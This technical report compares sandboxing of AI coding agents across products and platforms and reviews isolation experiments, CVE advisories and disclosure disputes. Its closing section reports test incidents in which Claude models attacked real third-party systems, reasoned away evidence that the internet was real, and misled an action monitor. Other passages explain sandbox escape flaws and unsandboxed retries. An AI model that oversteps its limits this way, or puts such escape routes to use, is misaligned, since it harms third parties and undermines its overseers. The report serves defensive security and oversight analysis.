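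Placeholders work only for paths identified in advance, and Claude Code can't place one in every folder where a command might create a Git repository. Anthropic documents the resulting gap in its sandbox runtime, a separate package that can confine the entire Claude Code process. On macOS, the runtime also blocks writes to the hooks and settings of repositories that appear during the session. On Linux and in WSL2, it builds its list of blocked paths once, at launch. It searches a few folder levels for existing repositories but doesn't protect the hooks and settings of any that the agent clones or creates later. Anthropic advises Linux and WSL2 users to review whatever an unattended session created.

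On Linux and in WSL2, if a file called `HEAD` or a folder called `objects` or `refs` appears at the top of the project folder while a sandboxed command is running, Claude Code deletes it instead of preventing its creation. These items would make Git treat the project folder itself as a repository's internal storage.

Other makers handle missing files differently. The *Sandbox threat model* for Codewhale, a coding agent for the terminal, explains that users can list extra paths for bubblewrap to mount read-only. Codewhale silently skips missing paths, so listing a file that doesn't exist yet doesn't protect it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex protects a project's `.codex` folder only "when it exists as a directory". Codex may cover more cases, but users can't infer from this wording that it blocks a command from creating the folder.

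On Linux and in WSL2, Anthropic's runtime also ignores write permissions for folders that don't exist yet. The user will probably notice this because a tool fails. But if the runtime ignores a prohibition, everything continues to work and the user has no reason to look for a problem.

### What six products do when the sandbox is unavailable

Several makers document, in varying detail, what happens when the sandbox can't start. The table covers Claude Code, Codex, Zed, Codewhale, Cursor and Gemini CLI, the terminal agent described in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. The last column gives the newest version mentioned in the product's documentation. If no version is mentioned, the column gives December 2026, when the documentation was available online. "Not stated" means that the maker's sandbox guide doesn't cover the point.

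| Product | Platform | Mechanism | If it is unavailable | Who is told | Setting that makes it fail closed | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | macOS, Linux, WSL2 | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap elsewhere | Runs commands unsandboxed | Users who open `/sandbox` | `failIfUnavailable` | 2.1.285 |
| Claude Code | Native Windows | None | Runs commands unsandboxed | Readers of the documentation | `failIfUnavailable` | 2.1.285 |
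| Codex | Linux, WSL2 | bubblewrap and seccomp | Tries a bundled helper; nothing further stated | The user, at startup | Not stated | 0.115 |
| Codex | Native Windows | Separate accounts and a firewall rule | Switches to the unelevated sandbox | Probably the user | Not stated | 0.115 |
| Zed | Linux | bubblewrap | May run commands unsandboxed | Readers of the tool's output | Not stated | December 2026 |
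| Zed | Windows | bubblewrap in WSL | Runs commands in a normal Windows shell | Not stated | Not stated | December 2026 |
| Codewhale | macOS | Seatbelt | Runs commands unsandboxed | Users who run a diagnostic | Not stated | December 2026 |
| Codewhale | Linux | bubblewrap, if the user opts in | Runs commands unsandboxed | Users who run a diagnostic | Not stated | December 2026 |
| Codewhale | Windows | None | Runs commands unsandboxed | Users who run a diagnostic | Not stated | December 2026 |
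| Gemini CLI | macOS, Linux, Windows | Seatbelt, containers or integrity levels, depending on system and settings | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | December 2026 |
| Cursor | Linux | Landlock and seccomp | Asks for approval before running commands | The user | Not stated | 3.6 (May 2026) |
| Cursor | Native Windows | No file isolation | Commands return no result if an old sandbox setting is active | Users who ask support | Not stated | 3.12.17 (mid-2026) |
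| Codex, Zed, Cursor | macOS | Seatbelt | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | December 2026 |

Among these guides, only Anthropic's describes a setting that stops the program when the sandbox can't start. Codex warns the user at startup, before the agent has done anything, while Zed puts its warning in the tool's output, next to the result of a command that has already run. During an unattended session, a person may not see either warning until the agent has finished.

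Codewhale reports its fallback unusually plainly, listing the active sandbox as `none`. But its defaults differ by system. On a Mac, the mode `workspace-write` limits writes as long as Seatbelt works. On Linux, it limits nothing unless the user has set `prefer_bwrap` and bubblewrap is installed in the expected place. A company that copied its Mac configuration to Linux laptops would have a sandbox only on the Macs, even though all the machines used the same mode.

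Users have to enable Gemini CLI's sandbox, and how it confines the agent depends on the system. With Seatbelt on macOS, the default profile confines writes to the project but leaves the network open, so enforcing the reference policy requires one of the profiles that use a proxy. On Linux, users can run the agent's container under gVisor, but only if they name gVisor explicitly. The native Windows sandbox gives files and folders a low integrity label so that it can write to them. Wiesen rejected this approach for Codex. Google says that the labels remain after the session ends and provides a command for resetting them.

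According to an earlier edition of Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor's Linux sandbox requires Linux 6.2 and Landlock ABI 3, the version that lets programs control file truncation. On an older kernel, Cursor asks for approval instead of enforcing a best-effort version of the policy. A person may not always give this approval, because in the recommended Auto-review mode a classifier (a model that judges whether an action is safe) reviews calls that don't use the sandbox.

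### The argument over fail-open defaults

The case for failing open is practical. A developer who lacks one package can still use the agent, and most commands that an agent runs are harmless. A sandbox that protects only some machines is better than no sandbox at all. The agent also doesn't have to run unrestricted without a sandbox, since the harness can still ask the user before it runs a command.

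Claude Code's approval rules partly support this argument. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs a command without asking only if the command runs inside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, commands go through the regular permission process. A developer in Manual mode who is used to uninterrupted work therefore starts seeing prompts, which restore some supervision and give the developer a clue that something has changed.

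Prompts don't appear for every command, though. A user may have written a rule that allows all `curl` commands because the sandbox limited where `curl` could connect. That rule still applies without the sandbox, so `curl` runs without a prompt and with no limit on where it connects. Users also approve most of the prompts they do see, so prompts are a weak replacement for a sandbox.

People supervise an agent less once they believe it is in a sandbox, which is reasonable only while the sandbox's limits exist. This objection applies to fail-open defaults as well as to Landlock's best-effort approach. Vendors present the reduced supervision as a benefit. OpenAI, for example, says it is easier to let Codex work independently when users trust that the agent is "operating inside enforced limits".

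This objection is strongest for modes that skip prompts. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, the program generally doesn't ask before running a command, whether or not the command is sandboxed. The auto-allow rule then makes no difference, and the developers who depend most on the sandbox lose the returning prompts that could have alerted them that it was gone. If bubblewrap is missing, the agent's shell commands run with the developer's full access and almost nobody checks them.

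In the same mode, even when the sandbox is working, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands contact hosts outside the approved list unless the user has turned on a strict list or an administrator has locked the list. It also lets the agent retry a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking the user. For sessions without permission prompts, Anthropic recommends using a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime.

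Retries outside the sandbox show how much depends on the mode. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox. By default, the decision falls to

- the user, in Manual mode and in the mode that accepts file edits automatically;
- a classifier, in auto mode;
- nobody in `bypassPermissions` mode, because the retry simply runs;
- nobody in `dontAsk` mode, because Claude Code refuses the retry.

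Users can forbid these retries with a setting labeled "Strict sandbox mode" in the `/sandbox` panel. Despite its name, the setting applies only while the sandbox is running. If the sandbox never started, Claude Code still runs commands without it unless the user also sets `failIfUnavailable`.

Codex separates approval from confinement more clearly. OpenAI says that with the approval policy set to `never`, Codex stops asking for approval but stays within the sandbox mode the user has selected. A command that needs more access fails, and Codex has to find another way. Only the full-access mode also removes the sandbox. An agent can therefore work without interruptions and still be confined, provided that the sandbox has started.

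Failing closed also has drawbacks. In the forum thread *Error executing cascade step*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that since version 1.21.6 the tool has refused to run any command on Windows because it doesn't support sandboxing there. The user now runs each command by hand and pastes the results back, which lets them read every command but loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

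A refusal to run commands can also lead people to remove the sandbox. In *Shell/terminal sandbox fails to start on WSL2*, a Cursor user describes a fault that stopped the sandbox from starting and made every command fail. Cursor's support confirmed a bug in Cursor and suggested running shell commands outside the sandbox until it was fixed. One option was Run Everything, which has neither a sandbox nor prompts. For a user who chose that option, failing closed only delayed the loss of protection. The user would know about the change, but people can forget to reverse a temporary workaround.

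In a company that uses several operating systems, an administrator who requires the sandbox for everyone through Anthropic's server-managed settings will prevent Claude Code from starting on native Windows. Anthropic suggests applying the requirement only to Macs and Linux machines, or moving Windows users into WSL2 or a container. Under the first option, Windows developers can still use Claude Code, but without a sandbox, so the company can no longer make the same claim about containment for all its developers.

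The better default depends on whether anyone is supervising the agent. If a person approves each command, running without the sandbox is defensible as long as the approval prompt includes a warning that the sandbox is missing. A session without approval prompts should fail closed, because nothing else would stop a harmful command. Anthropic instead describes a single fail-open default, so people who run Claude Code unattended have to find and combine the right settings themselves.

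### How far documentation can be trusted

Cursor's Windows support illustrates how far the behaviour that a maker documents can differ from what runs on a particular machine.

In February 2026, Cursor published a post about building agent sandboxing "on macOS, Linux, and Windows". An earlier Cursor documentation page, *Terminal*, said that the Windows sandbox ran inside WSL2 with the same restrictions as on Linux. But a support reply in the forum thread *Sandboxed shell commands return no exit status* told a user on version 3.7.42, built in June 2026, that Windows didn't support sandbox mode for shell commands. Another reply, in *Agent Shell fails in Agents Window but succeeds in IDE mode*, said that the Windows sandbox in version 3.12.17 was only a network proxy and didn't isolate files.

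These statements may not all concern the same setup, because the documentation described commands inside WSL2, while the users in both threads were apparently running native Windows shells. The product may also have changed between statements. Either way, a company that relied on the February announcement could have believed its Windows developers had file isolation when they did not.

The settings screen was unreliable evidence too. Newer versions of Cursor hide the sandbox option on Windows, but a value saved by an older version can stay active. In these cases the old value made commands fail, so users noticed. According to the thread *WSL*, a WSL user's machine met both of the Linux requirements in Cursor's documentation, but the sandbox option didn't appear. Cursor's support replied that a setting for a legacy terminal could remove it.

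Documentation can also fall behind the code. OpenAI's Windows guide describes two native sandbox designs. Navigara, a site that tracks code changes, lists an August 2026 change to Codex that lets users select Microsoft's MXC as a third. Under that change, the setting that restricts which of the two older designs Codex may use doesn't cover MXC. An administrator who relied on the setting to require the elevated sandbox might not realise that users can still select MXC.

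Makers sometimes describe the same host differently. Anthropic advises checking whether Ubuntu restricts user namespaces, including on releases after 24.04 and in WSL2, whereas OpenAI expects no extra setup on Ubuntu 25.04 and Zed exempts WSL. The difference may come from particular releases or from one maker being more cautious. A developer can run `sysctl kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` to see whether the restriction is active on their own machine.

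## Experiments that measure isolation

The result of an experiment on how well a sandbox isolates a program depends on which machine researchers use and what they measure.

### How much of the host's kernel runs

In 2020, *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* tested how much giving a workload a separate kernel reduces its use of the host's kernel. On one server with Ubuntu 18.04 and Linux 5.4.13, the researchers ran the same four workloads (processor, network, memory and file writing) as ordinary Linux processes, in containers, in gVisor and in Firecracker 0.19.1, for ten minutes each. They used the tool lcov to record which lines of the host kernel's code ran. To filter out background activity, they also recorded an idle machine and counted a line only if it ran more often during the test.

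| | Ordinary process | Firecracker | Container | gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel lines that ran, out of 806,318 | 63,163 | 77,392 | 90,595 | 91,161 |
| Share of the kernel | 7.8% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| System calls allowed, out of about 350 | All | 36 | All but 44 | 53, or 68 with the host's network code |

Firecracker and gVisor limit system calls far more strictly than containers do, as one would expect. More surprisingly, both separate-kernel designs ran more lines of the host kernel's code than an ordinary process did, and gVisor ran slightly more than a container.

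Some of this comes from the test setup. gVisor ran under Docker, so like the containers it used Docker's network bridge and layered file system, while Firecracker used neither. gVisor also ran on its KVM platform, and about 3,500 of its lines in the processor test were KVM code. Its current default platform, systrap, doesn't use KVM, so repeating the study today would probably give a different total.

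Code coverage is only a proxy for security. It records which code a harmless benchmark happened to run, whereas an attacker can try anything the sandbox permits. It also counts every line equally, although some parts of a kernel have far more exploitable bugs than others. Finally, it does not distinguish between calls to the host's kernel made by the command itself, as in a container, and those made by the Sentry, as in gVisor.

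Coverage also counts each line only once, however often it runs. In the memory test, the kernel function that maps memory ran more than a million times for containers, 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 times for Firecracker. These differences are hard to interpret too, because an attacker may need only one successful call. The researchers write that coverage under small benchmarks "only provides a hint as to the security of a system". Their results show that a separate kernel still relies on a lot of host code, but they don't show that gVisor is less secure than a container.

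### Five sandbox products on one server

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running AI-generated code, using each product's default settings on one server with Ubuntu 24.04 and Linux 6.8. Among other things, they examined the seccomp filter on the program that runs each sandbox and ran 28 probes for details that identify the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers. They also checked whether a program in the sandbox could reach 14 features that past kernel exploits or container escapes have used.

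| Product | Isolation | System calls the filter allows | Host details leaked, out of 28 | Features reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 55 | 0 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | No filter | 0 | 11 |
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | Filter present, number unknown | 1 | 12 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 84 | 2 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | No filter | 10 | 11 |

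Products with the same type of isolation can differ a lot. e2b and microsandbox both use microVMs and leaked nothing, but only e2b filters the system calls of the program that runs the virtual machine. An attacker who took over that program would face another barrier in e2b, but would face one in microsandbox only if the administrator had added it.

Daytona's result depends on its configuration as well as its use of containers. Daytona's code starts every container in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default seccomp filter. An ordinary Docker container on the same server would have kept the filter.

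In the last column, a microVM's score can't be compared directly with a container's. Many of the 14 features in a microVM belong to the guest's kernel, so reaching one doesn't mean reaching the host, and arrakis's score of 12 doesn't make it weaker than a container with 11. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into an overall ranking, and they warn that a small attack surface limits the code an attacker can reach, not the number of bugs in it.

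The filters also allow more system calls than in 2020, when Firecracker's allowed 36 and gVisor's allowed 53 or 68. The older figures don't apply to current installations.

Even the choice of probe can change the result. In earlier runs, Andronchik and Lokhmakov's probe read only the main thread of arrakis's virtual machine monitor and found no filter. When they checked every thread, they found filters on 32 of the 33 threads.

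### Whether Firecracker's recommended protections held

AWS says Firecracker should withstand side-channel attacks, which leak data through shared hardware, and its setup guidance lists protections against them.

Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tested how well that guidance worked. They ran Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0 on one server with an Intel Skylake 4114 processor and Linux 5.10, and both versions gave the same results. The table groups their findings by the name of the leak. SMT is the two-threads-per-core feature that AWS recommended turning off.

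| Leak | Result in Firecracker |
|---|---|
| Medusa | Turning off SMT alone stopped only one variant |
| RIDL and related leaks | Turning off SMT alone stopped five of seven tests |
| Spectre-PHT | Data leaked between virtual machines with SMT on or off |
| Spectre-BTB | Data leaked between virtual machines only with SMT on |
| Spectre-RSB | The recommended protections stopped every test |

The researchers stopped all the Medusa and RIDL tests by turning off SMT and enabling a Linux setting in the host that clears leftover data from the processor's internal buffers. Most Linux distributions enable this setting by default, but AWS's guidance didn't mention it. An administrator who had disabled it for speed could have followed all of that guidance and remained exposed. One Medusa variant leaked data between Firecracker machines but not between ordinary processes on the same server, so adding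 a virtual machine created a new leak.

The Spectre-BTB result was puzzling because the kernel's status report listed a protection against that kind of leak. Google later described a Linux flaw that kept this protection switched off in some configurations. Weissman and colleagues found the same code in their kernel and assume it explains the leak. If they are right, an administrator who read the status report would have wrongly believed the protection was on.

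The researchers concluded that Firecracker itself adds almost no protection against these attacks and depends on the processor's firmware and the host and guest kernels. They thought AWS had overstated Firecracker's security and given incomplete guidance. AWS agreed that Firecracker doesn't provide this protection by itself and planned to update its recommendations. It also said that extra measures kept its own cloud services safe. The researchers tested only one server, so they could neither confirm nor refute this.

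Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues later published the study as *Microarchitectural Security of Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2025), with a revised abstract and without "AWS" in the title.

The researchers kept older processor firmware because an update would have disabled a feature that some tests needed, including three of the seven RIDL tests. For the Spectre tests between virtual machines, they also turned off a defense that randomizes memory addresses. A fully updated server might therefore leak less. But they tested only known attacks, so they may have missed other leaks. They judged the host's kernel fairly well protected against Spectre, and the main danger was to other customers on the same processor.

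### What SideKernel's 23 tests measure

SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for Macs. Its developer, Prasakis, compared it with four similar products using 23 tests based on difficulties that users had reported in a survey. Nine tests cover file sharing, five cover networking and nine cover setup. One test checks whether the user can paste an image into Claude Code inside the sandbox, and another checks whether an installed package is still there after a restart.

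A product passes a test if it has a built-in, documented feature for the task, even if it is awkward to use. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 tests, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM passed 12.

These scores don't rank security, and Prasakis doesn't present them that way. No test involves an attack, and some of the features that earn points make the boundary more permeable. For example, when a port opens inside the sandbox, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac. This earns SideKernel a point for convenience, but Prasakis also lists it as a risk because a malicious agent could use it to expose a harmful service to the host.

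A few tests are relevant to the reference policy, and on those the ranking can reverse. SideKernel can block the internet while keeping Claude's connection open, but it doesn't let the user approve other hosts. The three products with 12 points all let the user do this, so they suit the policy's network clause better despite their lower totals. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that microsandbox has no seccomp filter, which the tests would not detect. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

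### The nearest thing to a cross-platform test

A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that runs the same agent under the same policy on several operating systems and records which restrictions hold. The closest is *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026). Aegis OS gives each agent a private copy of the project and asks for approval before the agent transfers its changes to the original. It confines commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.

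Zhao ran 80 attacks in eight categories, including attempts to read credentials and send data to unapproved destinations. All of them succeeded without Aegis OS, and none succeeded with it on either system. Zhao then disabled the protections one at a time. Each time, the kind of attack that the disabled protection guards against succeeded again, which shows that the tests can detect a failure.

The study is a developer's test of their own product. It ran Linux in a virtual machine and didn't include a Windows host. It also assumes that the agent's built-in tools are disabled or go through Aegis OS, so it doesn't measure the common problem of tools that run outside the sandbox. Equal scores on one Mac and one Linux setup don't show what happens on an older kernel or after a failed installation.

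*Permission Denied* (2026) uses its benchmark, Boundary-Bench, to measure how three levels of restriction, applied through Linux's own access controls, affect an agent's success and costs. The results help a company estimate the effects of a strict policy, but the study takes the restrictions as given and doesn't compare operating systems.

### The missing experiment

A useful experiment would keep the agent, its version and the reference policy fixed, and change one condition of the host at a time:

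| Comparison | Setups |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Linux 6.6; Linux 7.3 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | With bubblewrap's security profile; without it |
| Container | Directly on Linux; in a Docker container; in the same container under gVisor |
| WSL2 | Project on the Linux disk; project on the Windows drive |
| Windows 11 | Administrator approves the sandbox setup; administrator declines |
| macOS | Current release; previous release |

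Codex would be a good first subject because it has a sandbox on all three systems. But on Linux it now uses Landlock only as a legacy fallback, according to Barbaste and colleagues. The kernel comparison therefore also needs a sandbox that relies on Landlock, such as nono, an open-source tool in Prasakis's list. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock has a command that reports which Landlock features a machine supports, and this would help the researchers confirm that the two kernels differ.

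A script should replace the model and send the harness the same tool calls on every host. Otherwise, if the model declined to try a forbidden action, the sandbox would look effective even if it would not have blocked that action. Tests of whether models can escape containers do not measure isolation alone, because their results also depend on the model's skill.

The probes need only dummy files and servers that the researchers control:

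| Clause | Should succeed | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Edit a project file | Create, shorten or change the permissions of a test file outside the project |
| Network | Contact an approved test server | Contact an unapproved one over TCP or UDP with a program that ignores proxy settings |
| Credentials | Read a project file | Read a dummy key with a shell command or the agent's file-reading tool |

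The researchers would first check that every probe works without the sandbox. They would then judge each result from outside, by inspecting the test files and the servers' logs. An error message isn't enough, because a command can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. For the dummy key, they would check whether its contents reached the harness.

Experimenters would record one of four results for each setup and clause: the clause held, it failed, the harness couldn't express it, or the test was inconclusive. Andronchik and Lokhmakov likewise don't count an inconclusive result as a pass. Each setup needs several runs because one of their probes of Daytona gave different results on the same server.

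The researchers would also record whether the harness warned the user before the first command, only afterwards, or never. The main outcome would be the number of setups in which a clause failed without an advance warning. The experiment should also include ordinary coding tasks, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass every test in the last column.

Some results are predictable from documentation. If the administrator declines the setup on Windows, Codex should fall back to its unelevated sandbox, and the forbidden connection should succeed. Deployers would learn more from a failure on a host where the maker documents no gap.

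### What carries over to a deployed machine

A laboratory result applies most directly to machines with the same software versions, settings and hardware. Weissman and colleagues' findings are a good reason to check an Intel server that runs Firecracker for several customers, but they provide little evidence about a MacBook with an Apple processor. The 2020 line counts apply even less directly to current installations, because gVisor, Firecracker and the kernel have all changed since then.

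Isolation depends on configuration in other setups too. One kernel setting determined whether several leaks worked, and privileged mode removed the filter that a Docker container normally has. An administrator can't assume that another machine is safe because it runs the same product, but can use these results to decide which settings to inspect.

None of the experiments shows how often deployed sandboxes are weak. The researchers chose their machines and products to compare designs, so finding no filter in two of five products doesn't mean that 40% of installations lack one. Estimating that share would require a representative sample of machines that people use, with their accumulated settings and failed installations.

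## Security advisories and incidents

Advisories and incident reports describe failures in products already in use. Many of the flaws in this section have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

### A policy with no approved hosts

Before version 0.0.16, Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the library behind Claude Code's sandbox, did not properly enforce the strictest network policy, which approves no hosts. Commands in the sandbox could make network requests that the user had meant to forbid, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), a copy of the official advisory for CVE-2025-66479.

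The official advisory doesn't name an operating system, but the patch indicates that the flaw affected Linux and macOS. Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479*, an entry in the security company's database, explains that the patch corrected what the runtime passes to its functions for those two systems. On Linux, the corrected version puts the command in an empty network namespace. Claude Code had no sandbox on other systems at the time, since Anthropic had released the sandbox in October 2025 for "Linux & Mac".

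The flaw was in the runtime, which misread the policy before setting up bubblewrap or Seatbelt, so it affected both Linux and macOS. It occurred only when the list of approved hosts was empty. An administrator who tested the reference policy with one approved package registry would have seen forbidden connections fail, and might then have removed the registry to make the policy stricter, which would have removed the network limit altogether.

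### The dispute over disclosure

Claude Code received the fix on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* (2026). That was 37 days after the sandbox's release. Anthropic's release notes for 26 November list a change to how the proxy looks up host names and several interface improvements, but no security fix. The advisory for the library followed on 4 December and credited GitHub user bendrucker with reporting the problem. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the problem a low severity score of 1.8.

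Aonan Guan, a security researcher who also reported the flaw, objected that Claude Code's users had received no warning. Guan told SecurityWeek that a team with the affected policy could not have known its network sandbox was off and got "no notice afterwards that it had ever been off". Guan asked Anthropic for a separate CVE for Claude Code. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Anthropic declined because "The root cause is in the library".

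Anthropic's answer reasonably explains why the CVE names the library, but it doesn't explain the release notes, in which Anthropic had identified two other fixes as security fixes only two months earlier. The name also affects who finds the advisory, because GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) files it under the library's package name, and people who search that database for Claude Code won't find it.

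Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users probably got the fix without doing anything. But users who never heard about the flaw had no reason to check whether a command had sent data out during those five weeks, or to replace the credentials that the command could have read.

Guan also argues that a sandbox with a hole is worse than no sandbox, because people without one know they have no boundary. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which gives this some support, since users were reviewing far fewer commands. But CVE-2025-66479 affected only the network limit, so a user whose file limits still worked was better protected against an agent deleting the wrong folder than a user with no sandbox. Guan's argument is much stronger for data leaks, where a user may have relied on the network limit alone.

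The low severity score is hard to reconcile with this. When an agent reads untrusted web pages on a machine full of credentials, the network clause may be the main protection that stops an injected instruction from causing a leak.

Anthropic disclosed a later flaw as a vulnerability in Claude Code itself. Before version 2.1.2, the bubblewrap sandbox did not protect a project's main settings file if the file was missing at startup, an example of the problem with nonexistent files described earlier. Code inside the sandbox could use this to run commands outside it, with the user's permissions, after a restart. MITRE's CVE record, *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), lists Claude Code as the affected product, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) lists the flaw under Claude Code's package.

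The record for this flaw shows a failure under bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses on Linux and in WSL2 but not on macOS. Mac users may also have been affected, because the record lists no platforms and gives no information on whether the Seatbelt rules protected the same file.

Another Claude Code sandbox flaw, fixed in version 2.1.64, also got its own advisory. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861*, the advisory said that users who receive standard automatic updates already had the fix and advised everyone else to update. Anthropic therefore had a way to notify Claude Code users, which makes its silence about the empty host list harder to justify.

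### A Docker Desktop flaw whose effect differed by system

A flaw in Docker Desktop, present from version 4.25 until the fix in 4.44.3, let ordinary Linux containers send commands without permission to Docker Engine, the program that starts and manages containers. A container could create new containers and control existing ones, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-9074 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Docker's first agent sandboxes had given their containers this kind of control on purpose.

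On some set-ups, a container could also mount the host's drive with the permissions of the user running Docker Desktop. The record gives Windows with the WSL backend as an example. On such a machine, a hostile command could have changed files outside the project and read the user's keys, breaking both file clauses of the reference policy. The record doesn't confirm the same access on macOS or Linux, although its wording allows for other affected set-ups.

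The flaw was present even when the user had turned on Enhanced Container Isolation, an optional feature that hardens containers. It was also present when the user had turned off the option to expose the engine's control interface on the local machine.

Docker rated the flaw 9.3, and its CVE record of August 2025 pointed users to the release notes for the fixed version. GCVE (2025), a public database that reproduces the full record, lists Windows, macOS and Linux as affected platforms. York University (2025) and the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) named only Windows and macOS in their warnings, so a Linux user who read either one might have put off the update. The university's notice also listed access to host drives as a consequence without limiting it to certain set-ups, which could have led Mac users to overestimate their risk.

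GCVE marks the flaw as exploited, with 70% confidence, based on one source from December 2025. It doesn't link the exploitation to AI agents. The flaw still matters for them because some rely on Docker containers as their main safety mechanism. If such an agent ran in an affected version of Docker Desktop, its containment could fail even if its own harness had no bug.

### Failures around approved hosts

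A second flaw in Claude Code's network limits was in the proxy. If a policy had a wildcard entry, which approves every host under a given domain, the proxy could let a command connect to a host that the user had not approved.

Guan says version 2.1.90 fixed the flaw, while Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the fix was already in 2.1.88, released on 31 March 2026. By either account, the flaw had existed since the sandbox's release more than five months earlier. Guan advises anyone who used a wildcard entry on a machine with credentials to assume that data could have leaked at any point in that period.

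Anthropic closed Guan's 3 April report as a duplicate, saying that its own security team had already found and fixed the flaw. Guan accepts this timeline but, Lyons reports, complains that Anthropic published no CVE, advisory or release note for the flaw. A spokesperson replied that the fix was in the runtime's public code, where "Anyone can view" it. But few users follow code changes in a library. The fix was visible there on 27 March, four days before Claude Code's users received it, so publishing it this way may have informed attackers before the people at risk.

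Exposure to both of Claude Code's network flaws depended on the wording of the policy. Two people running the same version on the same kind of laptop could have had different protection if one policy listed a single host by name and the other listed no hosts or used a wildcard.

Docker disclosed in June 2026 that its agent sandboxes did not apply the list of approved hosts to DNS lookups, the requests that turn a host's name into an address. Data could therefore leave the sandbox despite the list, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). A tester who only tried to open a connection to a forbidden host might have seen the sandbox block it and missed the gap. The record treats programs inside the sandbox as untrusted, so the product failed against the threat it was meant to contain.

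In the Claude Cowork leak described earlier, the user's files ended up in an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers. The host list worked as designed, because those servers were an approved host, and Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly".

Commands could contact only approved hosts throughout, but this did not keep the user's files with the user, because the proxy checked only the upload's destination and not whose account received it. Using Windows instead of a Mac would not have changed the outcome.

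Anthropic's fix checks session tokens and blocks certain request headers that could make its servers fetch outside content. To avoid a similar leak, an administrator has to check whether each host in a host list accepts uploads and from which accounts, which is much more work than recognising a trusted company's name.

### Test environments that were not isolated

The most serious incidents of 2026 began with a false belief about a test environment. Anthropic assessed four of them in September. Each occurred during an exercise, built by the outside partner Irregular, in which a Claude model had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the environment's configuration allowed it.

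| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
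| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised it was not |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this in depth |

The operating system had no reported role in these incidents. The models were said to have no internet access, but they did have it because of how someone had set up the environment. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released products, so the missing isolation mattered more than it would have in ordinary use.

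The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic had reported the other three incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but that review missed a set of transcripts, including the one from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had detected the intrusion on its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

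Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, but corrected this in September after closer study. It concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 at various points in its transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

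A statement in a prompt therefore can't replace isolation. If the statement is wrong, the model may act on it and may explain away evidence against it. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

The false belief could also mislead the software meant to catch such behaviour. Anthropic later ran a monitor that reviews an agent's actions after the fact on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic has since added live monitors that stop a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and set requirements for outside partners that run its models without the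 usual safeguards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet there, but in this case the testers had deliberately given it access. To test its own models, Anthropic recreated elements of cybersecurity incidents that other companies had recently disclosed.

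### Why advisory counts cannot rank platforms

Counting advisories is a poor way to judge which system is safest, because the official records of the flaws described above differ so much in what they contain.

| Flaw | Product named in the CVE | Systems listed in the record | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty host list | Anthropic's sandbox runtime | None | 1.8 |
| Wildcard entries in the host list | No CVE | No record | No score |
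| Unprotected settings file | Claude Code | None, but the text names bubblewrap | 7.7 |
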